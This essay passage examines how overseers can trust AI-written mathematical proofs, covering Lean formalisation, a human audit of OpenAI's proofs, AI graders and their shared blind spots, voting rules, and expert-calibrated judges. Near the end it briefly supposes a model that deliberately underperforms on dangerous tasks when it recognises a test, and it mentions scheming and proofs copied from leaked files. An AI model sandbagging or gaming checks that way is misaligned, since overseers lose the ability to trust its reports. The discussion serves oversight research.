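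A finished Lean proof also reveals little about how the model found it, as Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) point out in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*. The proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an overseer judging the model's conduct also needs to know how the model found it, because Lean's kernel would accept a proof copied from a leaked file.

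### One theorem, three claims

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science. A model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalised the main results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) assesses 18 reports on these proofs and distinguishes between the statement in the Lean code, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement OpenAI advertised.

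Lean's kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement written in the code. Someone who can read Lean and knows the subject has to confirm that this statement matches the manuscript. Judging whether the result is as new as claimed requires someone who knows the field's history. Reviewers of a chapter on the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, thought its proofs were very likely correct, but they wanted the chapter to make clear that its general methods were already established and that only the constructions specific to the permanent were new.

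The audit found no confirmed error in any of the main results. However, Sienicki and Sienicki were assessing their own work, since they organised the review project and contributed to its reports. They also used AI to help write the audit. Three of the ten chapters had only one report each, and some reviewers said they had not rederived every part of the argument.

The most serious reservation concerns a chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which is about how large certain convex shapes can be. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another, a specialist, found no false step but asked for major revisions because several passages were too compressed to verify completely. Sienicki and Sienicki call this "verification incomplete" and refuse to average the two recommendations.

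A Lean certificate shows that the theorem is true if the formal statement matches it, but that doesn't resolve the specialist's concern. The written argument could still contain an invalid step, as the pupil's working did when it gave 1/4. Anyone who wants to learn from the argument, or use it to judge the model's reasoning, still needs a reader who can fill in the compressed passages.

The reviewers raised a false alarm about a different chapter, which covered what happens when players attempt many copies of a game at once. One condition required the average chance of failing one of the remaining copies, given success in certain others, to be greater than a number δ. A bar over a symbol marked failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the chance of failure into the chance of success. With δ at 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, for example,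 the altered condition holds and the real one doesn't. The reviewers' objection was plausible for the formula they had, and they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Expertise in the subject would not have protected a reviewer who trusted the extracted text.

### Letting another model grade the proof

Many proofs have no formal version, and few arguments outside mathematics could have one, but AI models can grade ordinary prose. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on AI-written proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had already marked. The models' average balanced accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking cut one OpenAI model's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs.

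Naik and colleagues describe two ways graders passed flawed proofs. Sometimes a grader repeated the bad reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it filled in a missing justification without reporting the gap. A grader reading the pupil's work might likewise supply the division by 16 and give the pupil credit for it. Human referees imagine repairs too, but at First Proof they did so to decide how serious a gap was. One of the more successful prompts similarly had the grader repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

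Twelve prompts together led one small model to identify nearly all of 140 errors. No single prompt was enough, and with the strictest one alone the model found 108. An AI agent wrote the prompts, but it needed existing expertise to tell which ones worked. People had graded the proofs, and another model had used the correct solutions to describe the errors.

Research proofs are harder to check. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a test from First Proof's June referee reports, using three correct proofs and 13 flawed ones that contained 24 errors in total. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in one reading, and repeating the reading hardly helped. It found 66% when it first rewrote each proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checked the modules separately. About three-quarters of its objections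 matched errors the referees had reported.

The modules help because they bring an assumption and its use close together. In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. Comparing the two steps takes little expertise once they are side by side, so the same rewriting might help a human overseer. Barkallah and colleagues tested it only on models.

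The June test is probably easier than ordinary refereeing, because it includes only proofs that all the referees agreed on. In a separate test, a smaller model read 100 research papers with errors that their authors had later corrected. It missed about 40% of the errors even after eight readings.

### When the graders agree

More graders help only if they make different mistakes. NVIDIA entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with a system that wrote, checked and revised its own proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own graders had estimated about 32 points, and a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later gave the proofs about the same score.

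The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, so both sets of graders must have given those two proofs a combined total of about four points instead of two. The error is modest, but graders from four developers erred in the same direction, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a "shared blind spot".

The failure was worse on one of the practice problems, where three versions of NVIDIA's model gave a proof full marks in all 24 of their judgements but the outside jury gave it zero. The proof relied on a false claim of symmetry, and a counterexample disproved its answer.

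Moshkov and colleagues also compared voting rules on 300 proofs, treating the outside jury's scores as correct. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts from two versions of the model were favourable. The table shows the results under looser rules.

| Favourable verdicts needed | Flawed proofs flagged | Sound proofs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 98.9% | 81.3% | 0.59 |
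| 14 of 16 | 83.0% | 59.4% | 0.62 |
| 12 of 16 | 74.6% | 30.9% | 0.72 |

The strictest rule has the worst balanced accuracy, but it suited a system that could keep revising a rejected proof and stopped searching once it accepted one. A specialist who had to read every flagged proof would want a looser rule. These proofs were unusually hard to judge, so the rates would differ in ordinary work. Adding eight verdicts from the third version of the model removed only two more proofs, both correct.

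Graders must also decide how much an error matters. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 224 exam answers by high-school students, along with reference solutions and marking schemes. The best model matched an expert's mark on 38% of the answers and was at least two points out on 26%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, their marks matched the expert's exactly on 82% and never differed by two points.

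The models had instructions to identify the correct and incorrect steps before giving a mark. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro's mark was off by at least two points on 64 answers. In 26 of these, the problem was how it judged the severity of an error, and it often gave partial credit for reasoning the student hadn't shown. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. An overseer might do better to read only a grader's list of errors than only its score.

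The same models did better on AI-written solutions, where Gemini's exact agreement with the expert rose from 38% to 68%. This is encouraging for overseers, but it also suggests that a grader tested on familiar kinds of reasoning may do worse when a new model reasons differently.

Some AI graders add almost nothing. At the Ramanujan Challenge, three recent models agreed with the experts on 54.2% of the code submissions, the same score they would have got by calling every submission "partial". Giving the models automatic checks and AI-written summaries raised agreement to 63.3%. On written proofs, the same help made the models stricter but didn't improve their agreement with the experts. The experts had also read AI summaries and used an AI assistant, so their verdicts weren't a fully independent standard.

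An organisation can save expert time by sending specialists only what a grader flags. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, a study of AI-written proofs of Euclid's propositions. Two experts reviewed every proof that an AI judge had marked as wrong, and a sample of those it had marked as valid but different from Euclid's. They corrected only a few of its classifications. Experts can find a grader's false alarms by reading all the proofs it flagged, but they also need to read proofs it passed to find the errors it missed.

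### Turning a panel of experts into a judge

If the experts exist but are too few, an organisation can try to build their standards into an AI judge. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* how Forum AI, where they work, does this for answers about the news. Interviewers show senior specialists real AI responses and ask what they noticed and why, a technique based on Klein's research. Staff turn the interviews into written rules, which other experts use to label responses. A senior expert settles disagreements, and engineers adjust the AI judge until it reproduces the labels.

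The experts agreed fairly well. On a chance-corrected scale like kappa, agreement between two of them was 0.83 on source type, 0.72 on whether a response was politically neutral, and 0.65 on which way a biased response leaned. The last figure is just below Forum AI's own minimum of 0.67. The AI judge matched the settled neutrality labels with an F1 of 0.86.

Goldfarb and colleagues say that for choosing experts, "Domain knowledge is necessary but not sufficient". They also look for "evaluative judgment", which includes the ability to notice when an adequate-looking answer relies on unstated assumptions. Their claim is plausible, but they didn't test it. A test would compare a judge built from specialists who passed Forum AI's selection exercises with one built from specialists who failed them and one built from careful people with no background in the subject.

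Other evidence supports the claim that subject knowledge is not enough better than the claim that it is necessary. The clinician who did little better at judging difficult exam answers than someone who approved everything had plenty of medical knowledge, so knowledge alone was evidently not enough. It may be necessary only for some jobs. Writing a rule that separates state-controlled broadcasters from state-funded but independent ones takes knowledge of the media, but a careful outsider given the finished rule and a few examples might apply it as well as an expert.

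The white paper compares its calibrated judge with two AI coding agents that received a short description of the task and wrote their own rules for rating sources. Agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79 for the judge, and 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. But the agents never saw the experts' definition of a bad source, which included all commercial content. The comparison therefore shows that it helps to tell a judge the standard, but not that the standard has to come from experts. To show that, Forum AI would need to compare the experts' standard with one written by someone else.

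Forum AI also aims to capture how its experts reason, but its tests only compare the judge's labels with theirs. The judge could score well by recognising unreliable sources from some superficial feature of their web addresses. A judge that reaches the experts' verdicts for different reasons may disagree with them when the material changes, and somebody would have to read its explanations to find out whether its reasons differ.

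### What later work can confirm

Seeing what others can do with a result can give people confidence in it, even if they haven't inspected its proof. Sienicki and Sienicki could point to several follow-up papers within six weeks of OpenAI's August announcement. These papers support the original results in quite different ways.

One of OpenAI's chapters constructed a non-sofic group, an algebraic object that finite models cannot approximate in a certain sense. Two later papers used the same mechanism to produce new examples. This reuse is some evidence that the reasoning itself is sound, because the mathematicians had to work with the mechanism and might well have noticed if it failed. It is not evidence for steps they didn't need to use.

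Another chapter gave infinitely many counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of an infinite group's structure is preserved in a related algebra. A mathematician named Zhou independently found one counterexample, a pair of groups. That is enough to refute the conjecture, so if Zhou is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake. Zhou's result doesn't establish that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

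Even the strongest support for a conclusion may not show whether the original argument was valid. OpenAI gave a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer to a certain geometric problem within a factor of n^(1/400) of the best one, where n measures the size of the problem. A later paper by Song raised the factor to almost n^(1/8). For n = 1,000,000, these factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. An algorithm that can't guarantee an answer within a factor of 5.6 can't guarantee one within 1.04 either, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, as long as both use the same definitions and assumptions. OpenAI's conclusion would then be true even if its own proof were invalid.

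An overseer who relies on follow-ups therefore has to know which part of the original they support. That takes some knowledge of the subject, though less than checking the proof would. It also helps to know who did the work and with what tools. Zhou used an OpenAI model, so the two results are less independent than they look. Papers that merely assume a theorem add no support unless someone can check their consequences separately. An entry in a reference work adds no support either, because it shows only that people have heard of the result. An obscure result may attract no follow-ups even if it is correct.

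Another test is to check a result's predictions. Anyone with a computer can calculate both sides of a formula for π to a thousand decimal places. Agreement is excellent evidence that the formula is true but poor evidence that a particular proof of it is correct, because good and bad proofs of the same formula pass the same numerical test. At the Ramanujan Challenge, the experts judged only 6% of the written proofs correct when the accompanying code relied on numerical checks, compared with 52% when the code manipulated exact symbols.

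### Which substitutes suit fuzzy tasks

Formal proof helps least with fuzzy tasks, because it needs an exact statement. A reader commenting on John D. Cook's blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that formal verification can show whether a system matches its specification, but not whether the specification is right. The reader adds that when proofs take less effort, it is easier to revise the statement and try again. That could help with parts of a safety argument, such as showing that a program never sends data outside a network. But nobody has a formal definition of scheming good enough for a proof about it to settle whether a model is safe.

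AI graders can read informal arguments, but people know the graders' accuracy only on questions that experts have already marked. A grader with a balanced accuracy of 0.88 on olympiad proofs might be much worse at judging whether ten experiments justify releasing a model, and there is no answer key to check it against. Agreement between graders wouldn't show that they were right, since NVIDIA's graders and the outside jury shared errors.

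Calibrated judges are better suited to fuzzy tasks, such as assessing political neutrality. They can make an expert panel's standards explicit and apply them far more often than the panel could. However, they reproduce the panel's consensus, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set a different standard. If the experts have never learned whether their judgements were right, as in much of alignment research, the judge will repeat their mistakes on a larger scale. Forum AI settles each disagreement with a single label, which may also hide the experts' doubts, but it plans to preserve ambiguous cases in future.

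Testing predictions looks more promising, since people who disagree about whether an argument is convincing can often agree on what it predicts. Suppose a researcher claims that a model underperforms on dangerous tasks because it recognises when it is being tested. If so, removing the signs of a test should raise the model's scores, and an overseer can ask the researcher to write down the expected increase before anyone runs the experiment. But a wrong theory that makes the same prediction would also pass. To rule it out, someone has to think of an experiment for which the two theories predict different results, just as the cancelling trick and real division give different answers for 12/24 but the same answer for 19/95. This may take as much expertise as judging the argument would have. Even then, success in the laboratory doesn't show how the model would behave when the stakes are real.
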